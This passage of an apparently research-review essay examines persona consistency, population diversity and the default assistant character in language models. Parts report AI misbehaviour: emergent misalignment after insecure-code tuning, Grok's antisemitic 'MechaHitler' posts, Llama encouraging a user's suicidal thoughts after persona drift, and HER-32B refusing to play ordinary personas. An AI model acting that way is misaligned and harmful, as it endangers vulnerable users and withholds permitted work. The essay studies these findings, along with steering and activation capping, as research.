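A high R means each persona is steady, and a high S means the personas differ from one another. In the table of invented populations, R is infinite after all three kinds of training, while S goes from 0.22 before training to 0.50, 0.43 or 0, depending on the kind.

Across 15 commercial and open models, R varied from about 3.3 to 108, while S varied only from 0.66 to 1.04. Their correlation was −0.03, so models with steadier personas didn't have more similar personas. This is the best evidence here that consistency and variety need not trade off, although it compares finished models and doesn't follow any model through training. The low sampling temperature of 0.1 also makes every persona look steadier.

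Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly determines robustness and pretraining mainly determines susceptibility, because robustness depends strongly on which company made the model and susceptibility doesn't. The inference is shaky, since companies also differ in their pretraining.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) applied the measures to four models before and after fine-tuning them on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

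Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced robustness by 75% on average and raised susceptibility by 70%, meaning that personas became less steady and, on this measure, differed more from each other. The larger differences hardly made the range of views richer, because the answers had moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before tuning and in 73% afterwards. If half the personas move from 2 to 0 and the other half from 3 to 5, the standard deviation between them rises from 0.5 to 2.5, but no moderate answers remain.

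Costa and Vicente call this "persona-model collapse", meaning a decline in the model's ability to represent distinct and coherent characters. It differs from persona collapse as defined earlier, because the average answers moved apart. Inside one of the Qwen models, however, the activations produced by 1,000 persona prompts varied along fewer effective directions after the insecure tuning. A single figure for the variance between personas can't show that they moved further apart while differing in fewer ways.

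The control result shows that fine-tuning can make a character less steady. Tuning on secure code reduced robustness by 60%, even though the code contains nothing harmful and has nothing to do with role-play. None of these models had been trained for persona consistency. Running the same questionnaire on Abdulhai and colleagues' model before and after PPO would show whether its personas kept their differences on moral questions not covered in their biographies.

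## What persona tuning does to a population of simulated people

Social scientists and companies use language models to stand in for groups of people, such as survey respondents or the users of a product. For this purpose, the personas have to stay in character and also differ from one another in roughly the way people do. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra training for role-play helps with this. (The lead author is not the Xiao who studied preference collapse.) On personality questions, the training mostly made the simulated population less like the human one, but on moral questions it widened the range of answers.

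### A population of 1,144 personas

Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, political leaning, hobbies and personality traits. They discarded 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant, but deliberately kept unusual but possible ones, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant. Eight models then played each of the remaining 1,144 personas in three tasks.

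The first task was the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 statements to rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The second was a set of 131 moral dilemmas, in which each persona judged on a five-point scale whether the narrator or the other people in the story were in the wrong. In the third, each persona introduced itself three times in free text. Only the questionnaire had human answers for comparison, from 2,058 participants in a US study.

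### Four measures of a population

Each persona's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, where personas with similar answers are close together. Four measures describe this cloud of points.

Coverage is the share of human respondents who have a simulated persona at least as close to them as their k-th most similar fellow respondent, for some small k. The human sample scores 1.00 by construction because it is compared with itself. If k were 5, a fresh sample of 1,144 people from the same population would score about 0.89.

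The Hopkins statistic, H, shows whether the points form clumps. It uses the distances from random locations in the space to the nearest persona (u) and the distances from sampled personas to their nearest neighbours (w):

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

For randomly scattered points, the two sums are similar and H is about 0.5. If the personas form tight clumps, each is very close to its nearest neighbour while most random locations are far from any persona, so H approaches 1. Evenly spaced points, as in a lattice, move H towards 0.

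Local intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent ways in which similar personas differ. Around a point on a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2 to the power d. The estimate comes from the distances r₁ … r_k to a point's k nearest neighbours:

d = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ/r_k), for i from 1 to k − 1)

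Coverage alone can miss a lack of dimensions. In one illustration, a single line winding through a human population reaches a coverage of 0.89.

The effective number of answer options is 1 divided by the chance that two random personas choose the same option (the collision probability). It is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 5 if all five options are equally common.

### Role-play tuning and the personality questions

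Two sets of models can be compared before and after role-play tuning. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on data about literary characters. HER-32B is Qwen3-32B after persona-specific SFT and then reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues trained a third model, CoSER-Qwen-32B, to approximate HER-32B after SFT but before reinforcement learning. The table gives the personality results.

| Population | Coverage | Options used | Hopkins | Dimensions | Trait gap | Fidelity |
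|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 3.69 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 3.36 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 0.92 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 3.23 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 13.7 | 0.94 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 2.35 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 0.92 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 3.58 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 0.93 |

SFT on characters narrowed the Llama population on all four measures. CoSER-Llama-8B's answer was "neither agree nor disagree" 83.7% of the time and never a rating of 2 or 4. The Qwen models changed in the same direction after SFT, but by less.

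Reinforcement learning raised the number of dimensions and the range of answers and made the population less clumped, but coverage fell again. Xiao and colleagues conclude that persona tuning narrows the population further, which fits the SFT results better than it fits HER-32B. The finished HER-32B is closer to people than the original Qwen3-32B is on three of the four measures. It is further away only on coverage, which means its added variety mostly lies where few of the human respondents are. Coverage is the most important measure for simulating those respondents.

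The shares of the coverage loss due to SFT and to reinforcement learning are uncertain, because CoSER-Qwen-32B only approximates the real intermediate model. If the real model's coverage was already 0.4 after SFT, then SFT would account for nearly the whole loss. The overall fall from 0.64 to 0.38 doesn't depend on that approximation.

None of the eight models is a base model, so the study can't show how much the first round of post-training contributed. Xiao and colleagues left base models out because such models don't reliably follow a persona description, and those failures would be hard to tell apart from a lack of variety. Murthy and colleagues tested one base model, which also fell short of the human range. Most of the eight are open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none is a general-purpose commercial system.

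Comparisons with people are also less reliable than comparisons between models. The human respondents were all in the US, while the personas come from several countries. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, since a worldwide population would be harder to cover. But each persona description assigns a low, neutral or high level to each of five personality traits, which gives at most 243 combinations, so a model that followed the descriptions perfectly might well produce clumps that a human population lacks. A model and its tuned version received the same descriptions, so the descriptions can't explain the differences between them.

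Coverage rose slowly as the population grew from 50 to 1,100 personas, but stayed well below the human level. Switching off Qwen3-32B's reasoning left coverage at 0.64.

Xiao and colleagues describe persona collapse as universal, but they use the term in a broader sense than the one defined earlier. MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, had a Hopkins statistic of 0.50 and 22.3 dimensions, so its personas hadn't converged on similar behaviour. Its coverage was only 0.06 because the personas answered so differently from the human respondents.

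### Fidelity and exaggerated traits

In the table, fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level in a persona's description and the persona's score on the matching statements. The trait gap is Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores of the "high" and "low" personas divided by the typical spread within each group.

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap above 6. A gap can be this large because the two groups are far apart or because the members of each group have nearly identical scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the group averages can differ by at most 4 points, so a gap of 13.7 implies that scores within a group typically vary by less than 0.3 points. Qwen3-32B's highly extraverted personas differed in age, job and country but were almost equally extraverted.

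This sameness can raise the fidelity measure. Suppose a third of the personas have each level of a trait, and a model ranks every "high" persona above every "neutral" one and every "neutral" one above every "low" one. If no two personas have the same score, the correlation is about 0.94. It can go higher only if personas with the same assigned level receive identical scores.

To show how extreme the gaps are, Xiao and colleagues compare them with personality research, where groups of people usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 and a difference of 2 counts as huge. This comparison makes the gaps look much more exaggerated than they are, because groups such as men and women aren't selected for the trait being measured. If a researcher sorted people by their own scores on a normally distributed trait, the top third and bottom third would differ by about 4.1. The gaps in the high-fidelity models are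 roughly two to three times that size, so they are still exaggerated.

Xiao and colleagues call this pattern a tradeoff between fidelity and diversity. The results support a tradeoff between fidelity and realistic trait gaps, but coverage doesn't fall as fidelity rises. Qwen3-32B has the highest fidelity and nearly the best coverage, while MiniMax-M2-Her is lowest on both. SFT on characters reduced the Llama and Qwen populations' fidelity to their descriptions, along with their trait gaps and coverage.

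### Moral questions and self-introductions

CoSER-Llama-8B had the narrowest range of personality answers of any model and the widest range of moral answers. The next table shows the same five models on the other two tasks. Its last column gives the share of variation in writing style that is between personas; the rest is among each persona's three introductions.

| Model | Options used, moral | Dimensions, moral | Dimensions, introductions | Style variation between personas |
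|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.99 | 41.8 | 16.6 | 33% |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 4.27 | 45.3 | 21.4 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.83 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 34% |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 1.95 | 28.4 | 19.5 | 23% |
| HER-32B | 3.21 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 22% |

Both finished role-play models used more of the moral scale than the models they came from, and their answers varied along more dimensions. A researcher who tested only moral judgement would conclude that role-play tuning makes a simulated population more varied. The moral task also required a single number from 1 to 5, so CoSER-Llama-8B's narrow personality answers can't be due to a general inability to use such a scale.

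However, the wider range may not reflect different moral views, because personas answering at random would use all five options equally and score 5. Political leaning explained 0.2% to 0.5% of the variation in moral answers. With four political labels and 1,144 personas, chance alone would produce about 0.3%, so the assigned politics had no detectable effect in most models. That may be reasonable, because the dilemmas are about personal disputes and the prompt told each persona to judge as an impartial observer. Researchers could test whether the answers depend on the persona rather than chance by giving each persona each dilemma several times, as Costa and colleagues did with their morality questionnaire.

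The self-introductions do include repeated samples, and in them the share of style variation that was between personas fell in both families. HER-32B's introductions had the most dimensions of the five, but 78% of their style variation was between attempts at the same persona. Some of the variety that role-play tuning adds is therefore inconsistency within a persona, at least in style.

Tuning also changed which attributes appeared in the introductions. Llama's introductions stated the persona's political leaning 73% of the time, compared with 52% for CoSER-Llama-8B. For the Qwen models, the figure fell from 73% to 18% after SFT, then rose to 68% after reinforcement learning. CoSER-Qwen-32B wrote much shorter introductions than the other two Qwen models, which probably explains much of the dip. Averaged over all eight models, introductions mentioned gender 89% of the time and social class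 only 23%, although the keyword search used to count mentions would miss class conveyed through a job or a neighbourhood.

HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona. It rejected one with an intellectual disability on the grounds that playing it risked stereotyping, and an accountant partly on the grounds that high neuroticism and low agreeableness seemed incompatible with a stable accounting career. Such refusals remove particular kinds of people from a simulated population, and an average over the remaining answers won't show that they are missing.

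### How much description a persona needs

If models keep only part of a 26-attribute description, shorter descriptions might do nearly as well. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) gave seven chat models 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Each model answered as the same 20 people, described in increasing detail. Another model split the answers into separate opinions, and Yao measured how far apart the opinions' embeddings were and how many distinct clusters they formed. The table averages the seven models' scores. The cluster counts come from equal-sized samples of opinions.

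| Description | Mean embedding distance | Clusters of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None ("a helpful assistant") | 0.599 | 76 |
| One sentence naming an occupation | 0.659 | 105 |
| Name, age, race, gender, occupation and location | 0.652 | 99 |
| The same, plus education, income, religion and politics | 0.655 | 102 |
| The same, plus a 150-word biography | 0.672 | 105 |

The single sentence about an occupation accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain in distance and all of the gain in clusters. Adding demographic details to the occupation reduced the distance for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini but raised it for DeepSeek and Llama. In a blinded test, human readers judged the occupation-only answers broader 38% of the time and the more detailed personas' answers broader 29% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

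These scores measure variety in meaning rather than in stance, so a teacher and a farmer who oppose compulsory voting for different reasons would still raise the scores. Yao acknowledges that the measures show how many viewpoints appear, not whether each is as common as it is in a real population.

Yao also recommends adding personas rather than describing each one in more detail. When the 20 people were divided into four groups of five, 59% to 82% of one group's clusters had no close match in another, compared with about 30% between two halves of one set of no-persona answers. This comparison overstates the support for the recommendation, because each group of five produced only about 50 opinions per question, while each half of the no-persona answers contained well over 100, and smaller sets leave more clusters unmatched by chance.

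Results for wording are similar. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared one-sentence personas with their opening words alone, such as "a PR manager" without the clause about influencers and press releases. They measured how much a compression program could shrink the answers to 100 creative-writing prompts. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a higher compression ratio means more repetition. DeepSeek-V3's ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with the short description and 2.27 with the full one. Llama-3.3-70B's was 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with either description. Asking Llama for shorter answers, without a persona, lowered the ratio further, to 2.57.

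Each set in this test contains one answer to each of the 100 prompts, so the answers differ a good deal whatever the persona. A test with many personas answering the same prompt would be more sensitive. The personas also made Llama repeat long phrases across answers more often, but they made DeepSeek-V3 do so less often.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) represented each persona as a point by averaging a model's internal activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions. They measured the average distance between these points, then added attributes to the persona descriptions step by step.

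| Model | Base: age and gender | Base: five attributes | Tuned: age and gender | Tuned: five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 9.1 | 6.0 | 14.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 8.2 | 5.8 | 14.2 | 6.4 |

The distance between personas shrank as their descriptions grew, and by a larger percentage in the tuned models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that alignment amplifies the collapse. But the tuned models' personas started further apart, and with five attributes they were about as far apart as the base models'. So these results don't show that tuning made richly described personas more alike. The study also reports two different distances for the five-attribute personas in the tuned Qwen-72B, 9.8 in a figure and 5.9 in the results table.

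In a second test, which bears more directly on opinions, Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose pairs of demographic groups that strongly disagree in real surveys and checked whether the pairs that disagreed most were also furthest apart in the models' answers. On political questions, the correlation was 0.14 for the Qwen-72B base model and −0.12 for its tuned version. It barely differed between base and tuned versions for Qwen3-8B (0.30 and 0.26) or Llama (−0.26 for both). Restricting the test to strongly disagreeing pairs makes any correlation harder to detect, so the low values may understate how well the models separate groups in general.

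### Simulated and human survey answers

Models similarly exaggerate differences between personas when they simulate opinion surveys. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from the attributes of real European Social Survey participants in 28 countries. It compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own answers. Among the real participants, the attributes used to build the personas explained 19% of the variance in answers. In the simulations, the same attributes produced variance equal to 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

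The remaining 81% of the human variance is disagreement between people who fit the same description. Two retired teachers in the same town, with the same income and politics, may disagree about compulsory voting, and each may hold the same view for years. Asking the model again doesn't recreate this disagreement. Repeated answers added variation equal to only 12% of this 81%, or about 10% of the total human variance. The simulated public therefore disagreed far too little among people who fit the same description, and too much between people who fit different ones.

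*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the same distortion in three model families and three surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance among simulated people as among real people. Answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated, so a simulated person's view on one issue predicted the others too well. Existing remedies could make individuals' answers unstable. With one Qwen model, simulated respondents' repeated answers were only 33% to 59% as reliable as those of real people asked ten days apart, so a repeated survey would have shown about twice the real amount of opinion change.

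Demographic attributes have limited predictive power. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier in which such attributes explained less than 10% of the variance in people's answers on most subjective tasks. A simulation that gives these attributes more weight than they have in real people's answers will exaggerate the differences between groups, and even with the correct weight it will not predict individuals' answers well.

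Persona prompts don't reliably improve the match with human answers either. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested two open chat models on more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Personas brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match worse. Most questions changed little, while a few questions and some underrepresented groups accounted for much of the distortion. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that persona prompting works better where people largely agree, which would make it weakest on contested questions.

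These survey studies show how existing assistants play personas. None compares a model before and after role-play tuning, so they can't confirm that the tuning causes the overly sharp divisions. Xiao and colleagues found exaggerated traits in general-purpose models as well.

Training on the answers of a whole population can have the opposite effect from training on characters. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the shares of Americans who chose each option in Pew surveys. On questions left out of training, the average distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Choosing a single better sampling temperature for the untuned model reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement may come from less extreme probabilities and the rest from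 better knowledge of public opinion. The model learned how opinion divides on each question separately and had no personas, so the test can't show whether its simulated supporters of one policy would hold the same combinations of other views as real supporters.

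## How the default assistant character limits the views expressed

Most users never describe a persona to the model, so they talk to the default assistant. If that character expresses few views, those are the only views these users see, even if the model can imitate many other people.

### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an origin for this character in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on a research blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many real people and fictional characters, because predicting how a text continues often means predicting what a particular person would write. Post-training then selects one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. They credit the idea to earlier writers.

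Formally, the persona selection model starts from a probability distribution over characters, which the base model has learned from its text. Each training example then acts as evidence about which character is speaking. For a character c, a prompt x and an answer y, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Characters who would probably have given the answer gain weight, and the others lose it.

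In the earlier example of ten kinds of writer, selecting one kind removed the favourites of the other nine. On this account, training examples about unrelated subjects can select a kind of writer too. Suppose a base model imitates columnists 80% of the time and professional advisers 20% of the time. When asked about compulsory voting, columnists argue for a side 90% of the time and otherwise give a balanced survey, while advisers give the survey 90% of the time. At first, 26% of the model's answers are surveys. A developer then trains it on five polite answers about cooking, each three times as likely to come from an adviser as from a columnist. The odds that the model is imitating an adviser rise from 1:4 to about 61:1, and surveys rise to 89% of its answers about voting.

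Models sometimes learn far more than their training examples contain. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it answered other questions as if it were the 19th century and gave the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment the same way. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to adopt a malicious character. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and the model does not become broadly harmful.

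Research on models' internal features also gives this account some support. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified features that correspond to misaligned personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that had the most control over emergent misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The account would also explain why base models gave such uniform metaphors after Fortier and colleagues added the greeting "Sure! Happy to help", which is strong evidence about who is speaking.

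Post-training leaves a distribution over characters, which a conversation can shift further. Training narrows the views a model expresses only if it concentrates this distribution on a few characters and those characters agree with each other. Marks and colleagues measured neither condition, and they explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is a single character that stays the same across contexts.

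The account given by Marks and colleagues is also hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a coherent character and failing. They may be right, but they could explain almost any behaviour that didn't fit their account the same way. They also concede that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the internal evidence in their favour.

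In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive writes that Claude's favourite books, invented memories and preferred cities suggest an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley. Claude could have acquired these tastes without being trained to have them, because people's tastes and politics correlate with their vocabulary. A model trained to value "human flourishing" may also pick up the other habits of people who use that phrase. The evidence is a collection of conversations, some of them found on Twitter, and guive reports that the answers vary a good deal when the questions are repeated, though they stay within a recognisable type.

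In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. The essay also describes a small experiment in which guive got similar answers from a Llama base model that had had no assistant training. The prompt contained part of Grok's published instructions and some politically incorrect replies to a post by Elon Musk. A reader objected that the prompt's invented names still hinted at Grok. The result recurred with new names, but it took more attempts. Evidently, a few cues can lead a model to take on a whole political persona, at least when the cues are this crude.

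### A direction for the assistant character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of three tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and answered the same 240 questions in each role under five different role prompts. A judge model discarded answers that didn't express the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role, and Lu and colleagues did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

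v = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the role vectors differ most. The first direction closely matched the axis, and the roles had similar positions along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). Evaluators and consultants were towards one end, and ghosts and bards towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this direction but well inside the range on the next nine, so the main way the characters differ is roughly in how much they resemble the assistant.

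Persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary assistant replies. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the reply. A model's view on compulsory voting could easily be part of that remainder, in which case keeping the model at one place on the axis would not determine its view.

Steering adds a multiple of the vector v to the activations while the model generates text. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When it was steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in this direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona. For example,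 Llama endorsed vandalism and cyber attacks when playing an eco-extremist without steering, but suggested boycotts and reports to regulators when steered.

In that example, steering changed what the persona advocated as well as how it spoke. A developer would want that change in an extremist persona. But if the same steering made a fierce opponent of compulsory voting sound mild, it would reduce persona fidelity on a legitimate opinion. The example was also one of a few that Lu and colleagues selected, so it can't show how often steering changes the position a persona advocates.

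Their base-model experiment comes closer to measuring the range of views. They took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, used it to steer the corresponding base models, and had the base models complete phrases such as "My job is to" 400 times at each steering strength. Towards the assistant end, the speakers more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and similar professionals. Mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose fell significantly in both models, and Llama's speakers became less likely to call themselves creative, curious or open-minded. Steering towards the assistant end therefore makes certain kinds of speakers more likely even without assistant training, and different kinds of people tend to hold different views. However, the experiment did not ask the speakers for their views, and steering a base model is only a rough substitute for training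 it.

Post-training holds the model near this position only loosely. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to the assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it, which is called persona drift, in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. Requests for a specific authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, also caused drift.

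Drift matters because models far from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often, although the role made a difference: a demon was worse than an angel at the same distance. To limit it, Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping, which changes an activation h only when its component along v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With v scaled to length 1, this raises the component exactly to τ. On prompts that assigned harmful personas, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model can still write convincingly in someone else's voice. Capping might weaken that ability, since requests for such a voice cause drift. A test of in-context steerability on ordinary political opinions would show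 whether it does.

### Chat templates as a cue

A chat template is a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If these tokens indicate which character is speaking, removing them should make a tuned model's answers more varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks that included explanations, stories and recommendations. Answers without the template were more diverse in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B on one set of short stories, the mean embedding distance rose from 0.19 to 0.38.

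When asked for a random news item 1,024 times, one model wrote almost entirely about science with the template, but covered sport, health and politics without it. Raising the temperature or asking for creativity made the responses with the template more varied, but on most tasks they were still less varied than those without it.

Yun and colleagues also tried partial templates. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones recovered only a little variety. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, with no special tokens, left more variety than the full template but still much less than the bare instruction. This fits the persona account, because the word "assistant" is enough to identify the character.

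Another of their experiments fits it less well. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same instruction data with and without a template. The first three score columns are mean embedding distances, and the last is accuracy on school mathematics.

| Training and prompting | Long stories | Short stories | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 39% |
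| Template in training only | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 24% |
| No template in either | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 44% |

The model trained without a template stayed more varied than the one trained with it, although both learned from the same answers. This suggests that the demonstrations alone do not select the character. Yun and colleagues report that the model trained without a template also did better on a test of general response quality. Perhaps training with template markers confines the assistant's habits to text that carries them, while training without markers mixes those habits with everything else the model has learned. The comparison covers only one small model, and the difference was slight on short stories.

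The second row also shows why dropping the template from a finished assistant is a poor remedy. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt no longer matched the training, so some of the added variety may come from worse answers. All the scores measure meaning or topic, and no one has yet tested whether a bare instruction would bring back arguments on both sides of a contested question.

### One approach to advice

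The most direct measurements of a uniform default character come from research on personal advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) classified replies by whether they comfort or challenge the person, and by whether they support a realistic view of the situation and the person's own choice. The constructive types are the "Healer", who comforts, and the "Stoic", who challenges. An "Enabler" comforts but bypasses the person's judgement or accepts unsupported claims, and a "Doomer" is harsh and offers no way forward. A "Technician" gives neutral, practical help.

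One study compared highly rated human replies to 1,280 situations on Reddit with replies from three commercial models from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge model sorted the replies into five approaches. It labelled 46% of the human replies as one of these, Healer, compared with 91% to nearly 100% of the models' replies. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Other judges found gaps in the same direction, but of different sizes.

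Kumar and colleagues call this persona collapse, but the term has a different meaning for the simulated populations of Xiao and colleagues, where many described characters converge. The prompts used by Kumar and colleagues assigned no personas, so this result is closer to default collapse, with the model taking an adviser's approach instead of giving an opinion.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that human advisers change their approach to suit the situation. But the replies presumably came from hundreds of different people, and each Reddit community had voted for the kind of reply it liked, so some of the variety must come from differences between advisers and between communities. A single human adviser might also comfort nearly everyone. The comparison shows what happens when people stop asking a forum of many advisers and ask one assistant instead.

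To see where the default came from, Kumar and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 1,652 situations. The Healer share was 27% in the base model, 70% after SFT, 78% after DPO and 74% in the final version. As with contested values in the same model family, most of the change came at SFT. Reassurance increased in the ratings of all three judge models, but the overall diversity of approaches declined in the ratings of only one, so the rise in reassurance is the better-supported finding.

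An assistant can be consistently reassuring and still express inconsistent opinions. If it comforts everyone, it could support both sides of the same quarrel in separate conversations, with its judgement of who was right depending on who asked.

### What developers publish about character

Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, according to the company's short summary, also titled *The persona selection model*. Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic's published constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant. They want this archetype to include traits that few fictional characters have, such as comfort with being modified and uncertainty about its own nature.

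They advise developers who want a model to keep its instructions secret to train it to decline openly to reveal them, because training it to claim that it doesn't know them would favour characters who are willing to lie. By the same reasoning, training a model to claim that it has no view on a political question, when its other answers plainly lean one way, could make it less honest in general. An assistant that openly declined to take a side would avoid this problem. They don't discuss this case in that passage, so applying their argument to it is an extension.

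Much of the practical work on character training is still private. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes fine control over a model's wording and manner as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. None of the studies above trained an assistant character and then counted the positions it took on contested questions. The closest evidence comes from the earlier WildChat and one-sided training experiments. Their results fit the persona account, but neither experiment varied the character while keeping the opinions in the training data fixed.

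Researchers could test whether a stable character narrows a model's opinions by fine-tuning copies of one base model to act as a cautious adviser, a blunt columnist and a curious teacher, using only examples about cooking, travel and software. They could then ask each copy about compulsory voting a hundred times and label the stances. If the adviser mostly surveyed the arguments and the columnist mostly argued for one side, character alone would have changed the range of views. Until someone runs this experiment, the link between a stable character and narrower opinions remains an inference, although researchers have measured narrowing in topics, meaning and approaches to advice.

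### One voice for many people

A steady default lets users learn what to expect and lets developers test a character before releasing it. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, Llama drifted away from the assistant character and eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Capping prevented this. Honesty is another argument for a steady default. Someone who asks an assistant whether voting should be compulsory may take the reply as its considered judgement. If the reply depends on a random draw, or on what the user seems to want to hear, that person has been misled about how much to rely on it.

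Simply copying human variety can also make an assistant worse. Kumar and colleagues trained the final Olmo model to imitate the Reddit replies, which raised the effective number of approaches from 2.33 to at least the human level of 4.08. But where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitations were harsh and unhelpful. In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked the imitations above the original assistant only about a quarter of the time. They answered similarly when asked what would help the person most in the long run.

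The case against a single voice is that it reaches so many people. A human adviser who comforts people when they need a warning fails only those who ask, but an assistant with the same habit makes that mistake with everyone who uses it, and there is no other adviser to correct it. The cultural profile that guive describes also reaches every user. guive argues that developers should work with experts in other cultures to write detailed characters from those backgrounds. This would give people a wider choice of assistants, but any one person would encounter a wider range of views only if they chose assistants unlike themselves.

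It may be possible to keep honesty and safety constant while letting the approach vary. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple classifier, using Olmo's activations from before the reply began, could identify 75% of the cases that called for a constructive challenge. Olmo's replies offered a challenge in 5% of such cases. Much of the information the classifier used was already in the wording of the post, so its success doesn't prove that Olmo used that information. Still, the gap between the two rates resembles the loss of steerability after one-sided training.

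To narrow the gap, the researchers had the model write its own advice with guidance from the human replies, trained it on the versions closest to the human approach, and then rewarded the quality of its advice. The model then challenged people in 51% of the situations that warranted it, up from about 16%. Unwarranted challenges rose from about 1% to 6%. In a second blinded study, 159 raters ranked its replies above the original assistant's 56% of the time for long-term help and about half the time for immediate appeal. The raters also judged its replies slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the judge models had predicted less harm.

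## Whether one balanced answer can replace many different ones

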